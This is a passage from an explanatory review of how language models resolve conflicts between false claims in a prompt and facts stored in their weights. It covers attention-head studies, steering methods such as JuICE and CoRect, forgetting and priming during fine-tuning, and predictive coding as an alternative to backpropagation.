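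Nobody outside the companies can measure a fact's strength or uniqueness directly, so the study used page views as a stand-in for strength. For uniqueness, it used the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and assumed that fewer edits meant a more unique fact. The two measures were uncorrelated (−0.002), and only page views predicted whether a model would keep its answer. After a model had committed to an answer, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect was uncertain for Gemini because it depended on how the analysis handled answers that matched neither option.

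This is weak evidence against uniqueness. The edit count covers the whole entry, so a new photograph of Ana would raise it as much as a change of employer. Most of the questions were also about facts that never change, such as who wrote a book. Marjanović and colleagues (2024), who included facts that change over time or that people dispute, found that uniqueness was the slightly better predictor. Their result may be more relevant to Ana, since new evidence most often contradicts facts that have changed.

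The evidence for strength also has a gap, because the main analysis didn't control for whether the model's first answer was correct. Without any document, the five models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly, so they probably guessed on many of the obscure ones instead of recalling a stored belief. The comparison between famous and obscure subjects is therefore partly a comparison between beliefs and guesses.

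Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one that named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. When the analysis dropped the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, Llama's difference between famous and obscure subjects shrank by about half but remained statistically significant.

### How the wording of a claim changes the response

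The effect of a claim can depend on how the prompt expresses it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including as a flat statement, a command to remember the claim, an appeal to an authority and a report of what somebody's brother believes. They gave the claims to open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion weights and analysed 16 of those models. For each model, they used only facts that it got right when the prompt contained no claim.

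For each claim they asked two yes-or-no questions, for example whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. A model counted as following the claim only if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and as following its memory only if it gave the opposite pair of answers. With $C$ and $M$ for the number of times each happened, the context-following rate is

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

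Asking both questions guards against models that tend to say no to everything.

Averaged over the models, the more effective wordings included commands, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children. Hedged claims, questions and reports of other people's beliefs were less effective. Some of these differences are sensible, since a model that weighs the reliability of its sources should give less weight to "My brother believes Ana works in Lisbon" than to "According to the company register, Ana works in Lisbon". But talking to the model as if it were a child provides no evidence about where Ana works.

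Part of the ranking may reflect how models interpret the prompt. Suppositions were among the most effective wordings. But if a prompt begins "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, a yes may be a reasonable reply within the hypothetical. Counterfactuals were among the least effective, perhaps because they don't assert the claim. The statistical test compared ranks, so it shows which wordings worked more consistently but not how much better they worked.

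Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models generally followed them less often than their base versions, although the tuned Qwen3-8B followed them more often. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger prior knowledge. But every claim in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether these models are better at rejecting errors or just less likely to accept any new claim.

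### Measuring what one attention head adds

To see how one answer wins, researchers divide its final score among the model's components. At the last position of the prompt, $N$, an attention head takes a weighted sum of information from all the positions up to that point and writes the result to the residual stream:

$$a_N^{h,l} = W_O \sum_{j \le N} A_{Nj}\, W_V\, x_j.$$

Here $h$ and $l$ identify the head and its layer, $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$, and $A_{Nj}$ is the attention weight on that position. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head extracts and what it writes.

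Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can apply the final matrix $W_U$ to one head's output separately. The difference

$$\Delta^{h,l} = \big(W_U\, a_N^{h,l}\big)_{\text{Lisbon}} - \big(W_U\, a_N^{h,l}\big)_{\text{Oslo}}$$

then measures how far the head favours the answer in the prompt. If a head adds 2.0 to the score of "Lisbon" and 0.5 to that of "Oslo", the difference is 1.5, and with everything else fixed this multiplies the odds of "Lisbon" over "Oslo" by about 4.5. A negative difference favours "Oslo", but it can arise in two ways. The head may raise the score of "Oslo", or it may lower the score of "Lisbon".

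The measure is approximate because it omits the rescaling of the residual stream before the final matrix, or holds it fixed, and excludes any effect a head has through later layers. Researchers therefore also change a head's output or attention weights and check whether the answer changes.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used both methods on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, with questions about capital cities. Some heads promoted the true answer and others promoted the false one in the prompt. Weakening a head that promoted the true answer made true answers much rarer. Strengthening it raised their share only up to a point, and never above 20%. The heads also seemed specific to geography and didn't work well for other subjects. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024) later divided such components into memory heads, which promote what the weights encode, and context heads, which promote what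 the prompt contains.

### Heads that suppress copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". The model gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases.

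Several heads in the later layers promoted the false word by copying it. Two heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10 (head 10 in layer 11), accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the true word. Both attended mainly to the false word, "Google" in the iPhone example, and lowered its score by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. They did little to raise the score of the true word, "Apple". Removing both heads reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. These results suggest that the two heads helped the true answer by suppressing copying and did not recall the fact themselves.

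Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, and true answers rose from 4% to 50%. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these heads suppress only false words or anything the model might copy. They put the true word in the prompt, so that the example would read "iPhone was developed by Apple" both times. If the heads suppress only words that contradict what the model has learned, strengthening them should not reduce true answers. But multiplying their attention by ten reduced true answers to below 70% in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Pythia often continued with words such as "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying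 in general, which helps when the copied word is false.

Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts. In the rest, where it had to recall the answer from memory, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of the time it gave neither the true answer nor the prompt's false one. Much of the apparent recall was therefore probably copying from elsewhere in the prompt. Pythia depended less on such hints. Where the name didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

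### Where the result fails to generalise

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues, who had meant to use only facts that the model could recall without the false sentence. They found that GPT-2 small recalled just 5,179 of the 10,000. After correcting this, they still found the same specialised heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 raised true answers from 5.0% to 46.2%.

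The results were much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. One head clearly promoted the false word, but support for the true word was spread over several heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true word, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether Llama spreads this work over many components or their method misses the right ones. About half of the final score for both words appeared only in the last layer, so the measurements may have missed something important.

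Changing the format of the prompt increased true answers about as much as changing the heads did. When the second sentence became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2's true answers rose from 5.0% to 49.8%. The original prompts give the model a sentence to repeat word for word, so the 96% preference for the false word overstates how readily it accepts a false claim in other formats. Strengthening the heads made GPT-2 choose the true word more often than the false one only for prompts about vehicles, computers and internet services, where product names often contain the company's name.

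In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. These effects nearly cancelled out over all the prompts, so the head would look unimportant in a study that reported only averages. Labelling it a memory head or a context head would be wrong for one of the two kinds of answer.

### When a head changes sides

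Li and colleagues found that a head can also switch between promoting the prompt's answer and promoting the memorized one when the subject stays the same. They gave Gemma-2b questions about capital cities, with either a single false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. They then switched off one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of the false answer.

| Head removed | After one false sentence | After a false paragraph |
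|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt contained a single false sentence, removing any of the four heads made the false answer more likely, so each head had been making it less likely. When the prompt contained a paragraph instead, the heads in layers 9 and 13 supported the false answer. These two heads have the same weights in both cases but receive different input from earlier layers. Li and colleagues call this mixture of roles a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory (what the weights encode).

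The effects of switching off individual components do not simply add up, which complicates attempts to control the outcome. In one test with false paragraphs, the unmodified model gave the desired answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the component whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when switched off alone.

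Li and colleagues explain the problem with a small theoretical model that has two attention heads in successive layers. The earlier head marks the word that followed a phrase the last time it appeared. If the later head receives this mark, it copies the marked word, say "Lisbon"; otherwise it outputs "Oslo", the answer stored in the weights. In a normal run both heads look like context heads, so an engineer who wants the remembered answer might switch off both. But with only the earlier head off, the later one would output "Oslo", so switching off both removes that answer too.

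Their method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), avoids this by using the head outputs from an unmodified run:

1. Measure each head's effect on a few examples (they used four) that cover the different kinds of conflict. Keep only heads whose scaling, up or down, never works against the desired answer under any kind of conflict, and select those with the largest effect.
2. Run the model normally on the new prompt and save the outputs of the selected heads.
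3. Run it again on the same prompt, adding a scaled copy of each saved output to what the head now produces.

If $a^{(1)}$ is a head's output in the normal run and $a^{(2)}$ its output in the repeat run, the model continues with

$$a^{(2)} + \lambda\, a^{(1)},$$

where $\lambda$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Take $\lambda = -1$ for both heads in the theoretical model. The earlier head's two outputs cancel, so the mark disappears. The later head then recalls "Oslo", and the method subtracts the "Lisbon" that it copied in the normal run. The result favours "Oslo" and pushes against "Lisbon".

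When Li and colleagues used JuICE to make Gemma-2b favor its memory over its prompt, the share of true answers rose from 11.3% to 75.3% when the prompt contained a single false sentence, and from 0.2% to 73.4% when it contained a false paragraph. A version that modified the attention heads during a single run reached 59.4% and 52.7%. The researchers had selected the heads using only questions about capitals, but modifying them also worked for other subjects, such as company founders and book authors. With different settings, JuICE can make the model favor the prompt instead, which raised Gemma's average score on five other tests from 45.0% to 66.2%.

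JuICE can't determine whether to trust the prompt or the model's memory. Somebody has to choose which one to promote before the model runs, and a wrong choice makes a wrong answer more likely. The method also requires two runs for every prompt.

### Entropy neurons and suppression in the late layers

Besides attention heads, MLP units called *entropy neurons* can influence the outcome. They mainly affect how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, with only a moderate effect on the ranking of those words. They write mostly in directions that have little or no direct effect on the scores the model computes with its final matrix $W_U$. But the model rescales the residual stream before applying $W_U$, so adding length in one of these directions shrinks everything else and brings the scores closer together.

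Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether these neurons also restrain copying. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, they selected 12 entropy neurons in the last layer and fixed each at its average activation. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of 12 other neurons. Fixing the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than fixing nearly all of the random sets, and most of the changes were towards the prompt.

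The effect is real but small. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had answered from memory, only 0.4% switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for the random sets of neurons. Among prompts where it had given neither answer, the figures were 2.5% and 0.3%. Entropy neurons may change the outcome in a few close cases, but they don't explain how Phi-1.5 settles most conflicts. The evidence was less clear in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where 7% to 9% of the random sets had at least as large an effect. Tighidet and colleagues looked only at the last layer, so similar neurons in other layers may have a larger effect.

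Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, studied the opposite failure, where the document is right but the model answers from memory. They used the logit lens on 500 such conflicts to rank the possible answers after every layer. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer and then lost its place. It led in the middle layers and fell behind later in 154 of these cases, and kept the lead until the last layer in the other 128. They conclude that later MLP layers overwrite the evidence with memorised facts.

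These counts don't prove that MLPs cause the switch. The logit lens can mislead, and a word that ranks first at one of many layers may never have been close to becoming the answer. The counts would be easier to interpret alongside how often wrong answers rank first and then lose that rank. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some rank changes may be legitimate reasoning steps.

Their method, CoRect, tries to undo the suppression without knowing the correct answer. It runs the model with and without the document and looks for words that the document makes more likely. Among these, it favours words in the document that receive a lot of attention in the last layer. Let $w$ be the row of $W_U$ for the chosen word and $u_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Wherever $u_l \cdot w$ is negative, CoRect adds

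$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

If an MLP lowers the score of "Lisbon" by 2, $\alpha = 1$ cancels the reduction and $\alpha = 1.5$ turns it into an increase of 1.

CoRect can misjudge a layer's effect because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. If the MLP lowers the score of "Lisbon" by 2 and that of "Oslo" by 3, "Lisbon" becomes more likely relative to "Oslo", yet CoRect would treat the layer as suppressing "Lisbon". The method also favours words that the document makes more likely, so it would tend to promote an error in an unreliable document.

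Different components may be responsible when a model follows its prompt and when it fails to. This could explain why Ma and colleagues emphasise MLPs, while attention contributed more to the outcome in the GPT-2 study. The GPT-2 prompts invited the model to repeat a sentence, and it usually repeated the false word. Ma and colleagues analysed cases where the model had failed to use the document.

### Deciding a conflict and storing a fact

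None of these experiments changes what the model has learned. JuICE alters the outputs of a few heads for one prompt without changing the weights. When nothing in the prompt contradicted the facts, Gemma-2b's accuracy was about the same with JuICE (79.1%) as without it (78.1%). The two suppressing heads in GPT-2 could alter the answer about the iPhone because they read the word "Google" in the prompt. Neither head needs to store the iPhone's association with Apple to do this.

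Ortu and colleagues found a possible trace of the fact at the position of the subject, "iPhone". In the early layers of GPT-2, the score for the true word was higher there than at most other positions. But Dotsinski and colleagues found no strong signal at the subject position for prompts about arts and entertainment, where the names rarely contain the answer. The early signal may therefore partly reflect words like "Microsoft" in the product names, and it doesn't show which weights encode the fact.

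Finding the components that settle a conflict is thus a poor way to find where to correct a belief. Suppose an engineer finds the heads that made a model answer "Lisbon" and permanently strengthens them. The model might then follow its prompt more often about many people and places, whether the prompt is right or wrong. It would still associate Ana with Oslo, and it would probably answer "Oslo" again if the sentence about Lisbon were removed from the prompt.

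## How gradient descent spreads an error over the weights

To change what a model has stored about Ana, a developer would usually train it on the new sentence. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the gradient for every weight. Training with these gradients is called gradient descent. Ordinary training has no separate step that looks for the false belief.

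*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes credit assignment, or finding which parts caused an error, as the essence of learning. The gradient measures only how sensitive the loss is to each weight, so a weight can have a large gradient without encoding anything false.

### A chain of two beliefs

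The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights in a row:

$$y = w_2\,w_1\,x.$$

Let $x = 1$ stand for Ana's name in the prompt, $w_1$ for the strength of the link from Ana to Norvik, and $w_2$ for the strength of the link from Norvik to Oslo. The output $y$ is how strongly the network places Ana in Oslo. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, it is 1. The new sentence puts her in Lisbon, so the target is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - 0)^2$, the gradients are

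$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = y\,w_2\,x = 0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = y\,w_1\,x = 2.$$

A training step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers $w_1$, the strength of Ana's link to Norvik, from 2 to 1.95 (2.5%) and $w_2$, the strength of Norvik's link to Oslo, from 0.5 to 0.3 (40%). These changes are the same whether Ana changed jobs or the firm moved, because the formula contains nothing about either event.

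Each gradient is the error multiplied by the other weight, so the smaller weight gets the larger correction. If the weights were $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, the network would give the same answer about Ana, but the two gradients would swap. Under the invented probabilities used earlier for Bayes' rule, the belief about Ana's employer was about ten times as likely to be wrong as the belief about Norvik's location. Gradient descent does not use these probabilities, and here it mostly changes the belief about the location.

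Further training on the same sentence doesn't help. As long as the steps are small, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays at its starting value of 3.75, so when the output reaches 0, $w_2$ is 0 and $w_1$ is still about 1.94. The network still places Ana at Norvik but no longer places Norvik in Oslo. If the starting values were swapped, it would keep Norvik in Oslo and no longer place Ana at Norvik.

Suppose a colleague, Ben, also has a link of strength 2 to Norvik. The network initially placed him in Oslo with strength 1. Training on the sentence about Ana lowers this to 0.6 after one step and to 0 by the end. The change is correct if the firm moved, but wrong if Ana left.

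If the training data also contain a sentence placing Ben in Oslo, the network can fit both sentences only by keeping $w_2$ above 0 and reducing $w_1$ to 0. Gradient descent on both sentences does this, and so identifies the belief about Ana's employer as the false one. This resembles Mayo's advice to test the auxiliary hypotheses separately, because the second sentence supplies the evidence that the first lacked.

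A language model may store Ana's city as a direct association between Ana and Oslo rather than as a chain. Or it may have several routes to the same answer, in which case gradient descent divides the correction among them.

### How a correction reaches other facts

Ben's answer changed because he and Ana depended on the same weight. Facts can also disturb each other when their internal representations are similar. A linear associative memory, a simple model of how an MLP layer stores facts, shows how. It holds a single matrix $W$ and answers a key vector $k$ with $Wk$. If the right answer is $v$, the error is $e = v - Wk$, and gradient descent on half the squared error changes the matrix by

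$$\Delta W = \eta\, e\, k^\top.$$

For any other key $k'$, the output then changes by

$$\Delta W\, k' = \eta\,(k \cdot k')\, e.$$

The update also applies the same correction to the other fact, scaled by the overlap between the two keys. This change doesn't depend on the answer stored for $k'$, so it is the same whether or not that answer was already right.

Let each output be a pair of scores, one for Oslo and one for Lisbon. The memory gives $(1, 0)$ for both Ana and Ben, and the new sentence requires $(0, 1)$ for Ana, so the error is $(-1, 1)$. If the keys have length 1 and $\eta = 1$, a single step corrects Ana's answer exactly. If Ben's key has an overlap of 0.6 with Ana's, his scores become

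$$(1, 0) + 0.6\,(-1, 1) = (0.4,\ 0.6),$$

and the memory now places him in Lisbon. With an overlap of 0.4, he would have scores of $(0.6, 0.4)$ and stay in Oslo, though less securely. A test that looks only at the top answer would find no damage.

A memory for language needs some overlap between keys. "Ana works in" and "The city where Ana works is" should have similar keys, because a correction to one should also apply to the other. Some editing methods deliberately insert a matrix of the form $e k^\top$, which has rank one, and choose it to limit its effect on other keys.

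Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use a version of this memory to explain why language models forget facts during fine-tuning. In their account, a stored fact survives until the leakage from new facts exceeds its margin $m$, the lead that its answer has over the next best one. They estimate

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j (k_j \cdot k')^2,$$

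where $g$ is a decreasing function, $d$ is the length of the keys and the sum runs over the new facts. Small leaks add up. A hundred new facts with an overlap of 0.1 contribute as much to $S$ as one fact with an overlap of 1.

To test the account, researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, which countries a set of invented places were in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew was 39 percentage points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop never exceeded 4 points, so the number of new facts alone doesn't explain the forgetting.

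The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
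|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order matches the theory's prediction. The amounts aren't proportional to the similarity, but they needn't be if a fact is lost only when the leakage exceeds its margin. Kaplan and colleagues claim to predict only the order. There were only four kinds of name, and other differences between them could produce the same order, since a name with more identifier pieces is also stranger in other ways. The theory also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but in the experiment they moved, about twice as far with realistic names as with random identifiers.

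The invented places were all new to the model, so the experiment measures how learning a fact affects neighbouring ones, but not what happens when the new fact contradicts an old one.

### Surprising words that spread to other answers

Leakage can also put a newly learned word into answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). For example, they trained a model on a fantastical passage about hurricanes in which people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The model then also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

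The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 such texts, ranging from simple true statements to scrambled words. Each contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. In a separate run for each text, they inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, where it replaced one of the eight examples. They then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and calculated

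$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over openings of}\ \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}.$$

The best predictor of this score was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the original text before training. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about 0.001 and caused very little when it was higher. The relationship held in Google's PaLM-2 and Gemma and in Meta's Llama. It also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, so it isn't just a difference between rare words and common ones. In PaLM-2, it was already visible after the model had seen a text three times, once every 20 batches.

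A keyword can have a high score and still hardly ever appear in the answers. For example, a rise in its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100. Sun and colleagues did confirm that larger rises made the models produce the keyword more often. Priming was much weaker after openings on a different theme.

The linear memory suggests a partial explanation. On the first step, the push on the keyword's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the keyword's probability, so it is almost the same for a probability of 0.001 as for 0.00001. The total change needed depends much more on the starting probability. To bring a word to a probability of 0.9, training has to raise its score relative to the others by 13.7 if it starts at 0.00001, but by 4.4 if it starts at 0.1. If a fixed share of every change leaks to similar prompts, learning a more surprising word causes more leakage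 in total.

Sun and colleagues tested a related explanation by tracking how well the models memorised each text over the first five training steps. Priming rose together with memorisation in PaLM-2, as the explanation requires, but not in Gemma or Llama. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

They found two ways to reduce priming. The first, which they call stepping stones, rewrites the text with intermediate statements that make the keyword less surprising. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM-2 it worked better than simple rewording or adding the text's logical consequences. The rewriting made the keyword more probable but kept the meaning much the same, so this result is stronger evidence that surprise causes priming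 than the correlation alone.

For the sentence about Ana, a stepping stone might be that Norvik has moved to Portugal or that Ana has a new employer. Either would make "Lisbon" less surprising. But whoever writes the text has to know which is true, or the model will learn a revision nobody has checked.

The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model still memorised the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. The results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Discarding only 4% had a mild effect.

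The weights with the largest updates are not necessarily where a fact belongs. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of the changes in PaLM-2, the model learned the text and primed as before. When they discarded the largest 8%, it still learned the text, but with little priming. The model can evidently learn the same text through changes to different sets of weights, with different side effects. Nobody has explained why the largest changes cause so much of the priming.

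### Training only part of a model

Freezing some of the weights can also limit side effects, because gradient descent must then correct the error by changing the others. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first asked the model each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

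| Weights trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| MLP, value matrix only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| MLP, key matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All of the MLP | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the MLP layers left forgetting almost unchanged. Training only attention protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones, which makes this method unsuitable for correcting a fact such as where Ana works. The model did learn the question format, so attention-only training may suit a developer who wants to change how a model responds without changing what it knows.

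The last row shows that training caused little forgetting when the data contained nothing new. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained. This fits the broad pattern, but not every detail. When only the attention query matrices were trained, the model learned just 0.6% of the unknown facts, yet it scored 90.1% on the old ones, slightly below the model with a trained value matrix.

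The experiment doesn't prove that facts can be stored only in MLP layers. These layers contain several times as many weights as attention does in this kind of model, so the researchers changed the number of trainable weights along with their location. In the key-value picture of an MLP, a new answer would be stored in the value matrix, but training that matrix alone taught the model few facts. With this training schedule, gradient descent apparently needed to change the keys and the values together.

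It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training all of attention does not prevent forgetting, but training only a single attention matrix does. Their detailed figures, in the table above, show the opposite.

Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which leaves all the weights free and changes the loss. It adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of a frozen copy saved early in training. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points, compared with 15 in ordinary training. Penalties on changes to the weights, including one that protects weights judged important, were much less effective at preserving accuracy on the old facts. The researchers argue that a penalty on weights is the same for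 two changes of equal size, even if only one of them alters other answers.

The penalty may work less well for beliefs that are wrong, because it then favours the wrong answer. Suppose the copy gives "Oslo" 90% and "Lisbon" 2%, and the new sentence and the penalty have equal weight in the loss. At the standard temperature, the loss for that sentence is lowest when the trained model gives "Lisbon" 51% and "Oslo" 45%. For Tomas, about whom the copy has no information, "Lisbon" also reaches 51%, but no other city gets more than 1%. The researchers used a different temperature, which would change these numbers, and the facts their model lacked were probably closer to the case of Tomas.

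### Settling the activity before changing the weights

Song and colleagues propose a different learning rule, which they call prospective configuration. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first shifts to a pattern that would produce the right output, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

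The rule occurs naturally in predictive coding networks, a family of models from neuroscience. In such a network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the energy is the total squared error of these predictions. With linear layers, it is

$$E = \sum_l \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \varepsilon_l \rVert^2, \qquad \varepsilon_l = x_l - W_l\, x_{l-1}.$$

Learning from one example takes three steps:

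1. Fix the first layer at the input and the last layer at the target.
2. Let the activity of the layers between them change until the energy stops falling, using $\Delta x_l = \gamma\,(-\varepsilon_l + W_{l+1}^\top \varepsilon_{l+1})$.
3. Change each weight matrix by $\Delta W_l = \alpha\, \varepsilon_l\, x_{l-1}^\top$.

The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the step sizes. The third formula has the same form as the linear memory's update, an error multiplied by a key, but the error and the key now both come from the settled activity.

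Song and colleagues illustrate the rule with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. The smallest network for this example has one input that feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds two outputs. All the weights are 1, so both outputs are 1 at first. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

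Backpropagation lowers the weight to the sound and also the weight into the hidden neuron, which weakens the smell. In the predictive coding network, the hidden neuron first settles at $\tfrac{2}{3}$, the value with the lowest energy. At that level the smell is too weak by $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the rule strengthens the weight to the smell at the same time as it weakens the other two. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 has these results:

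| | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Prospective configuration corrects the sound more slowly than backpropagation here, but the smell loses only 0.17 per unit of correction, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation.

The protection depends on the bear having smelled the salmon that day. If the smell is unobserved, its output settles along with the hidden neuron, so no error appears there to compensate for. One step then lowers the smell output to 0.90 and the sound output to 0.86. Relative to the correction in sound, this does slightly more damage to the smell than backpropagation does.

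Ana's case is like this, because the sentence about Lisbon gives no information about Norvik or Ben. In the two-weight chain, the activity between the links settles at 1.6 instead of 2, and the changes to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are in the ratio 0.4 to 1.28, compared with 0.5 to 2 under backpropagation. The split is a little more even, but the rule still mostly weakens Norvik's link to Oslo, and with enough training it would also remove that link. The rule has no more information than backpropagation about which link is false.

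### Evidence from small networks

Song and colleagues measure interference with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in a network's output and the change that was needed. A value of 1 means the output moved straight towards the target. In the first learning step of the bear example, alignment is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for prospective configuration. In randomly generated linear networks of up to 25 layers, alignment fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under prospective configuration.

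They then compared the two rules on learning tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In one task, a network alternated between two halves of FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and it forgot less and relearned faster with prospective configuration. In another, they regularly shuffled the meanings of five of the ten output neurons, so that part of what the network had learned became wrong while the rest stayed right. Prospective configuration had a particularly large advantage here, which they attribute partly to its ability to detect which weights to change. This test is the closest to learning from contradictory evidence, but its training data, unlike the sentence about Ana, still included examples of the classes that had not changed.

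The standard FashionMNIST network had four layers, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. The researchers avoided the much larger networks that do best on this task because they exceed 95% accuracy with either rule, leaving nothing to compare. They also found advantages with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and on three simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. In most tasks, the network's activity took about 60 rounds to settle before each weight change, so the rule takes a lot of computation on ordinary computers.

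### Why the advantage may shrink in language models

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out for linear networks why the rule interferes less. Let $r$ be the output error and $M_l$ the product of all the weight matrices after layer $l$. Each layer contributes to the change in output, and for backpropagation the sum is

$$\Delta \hat{y} \propto \sum_l c_l\, M_l M_l^\top r,$$

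where each $c_l$ is a number. The matrices $M_l M_l^\top$ can turn the correction away from $r$. In predictive coding, the inverse of their sum, $S^{-1}$ with $S = \sum_l M_l M_l^\top$, also acts on $r$. If the numbers $c_l$ are equal, the matrices cancel and the output moves straight towards the target.

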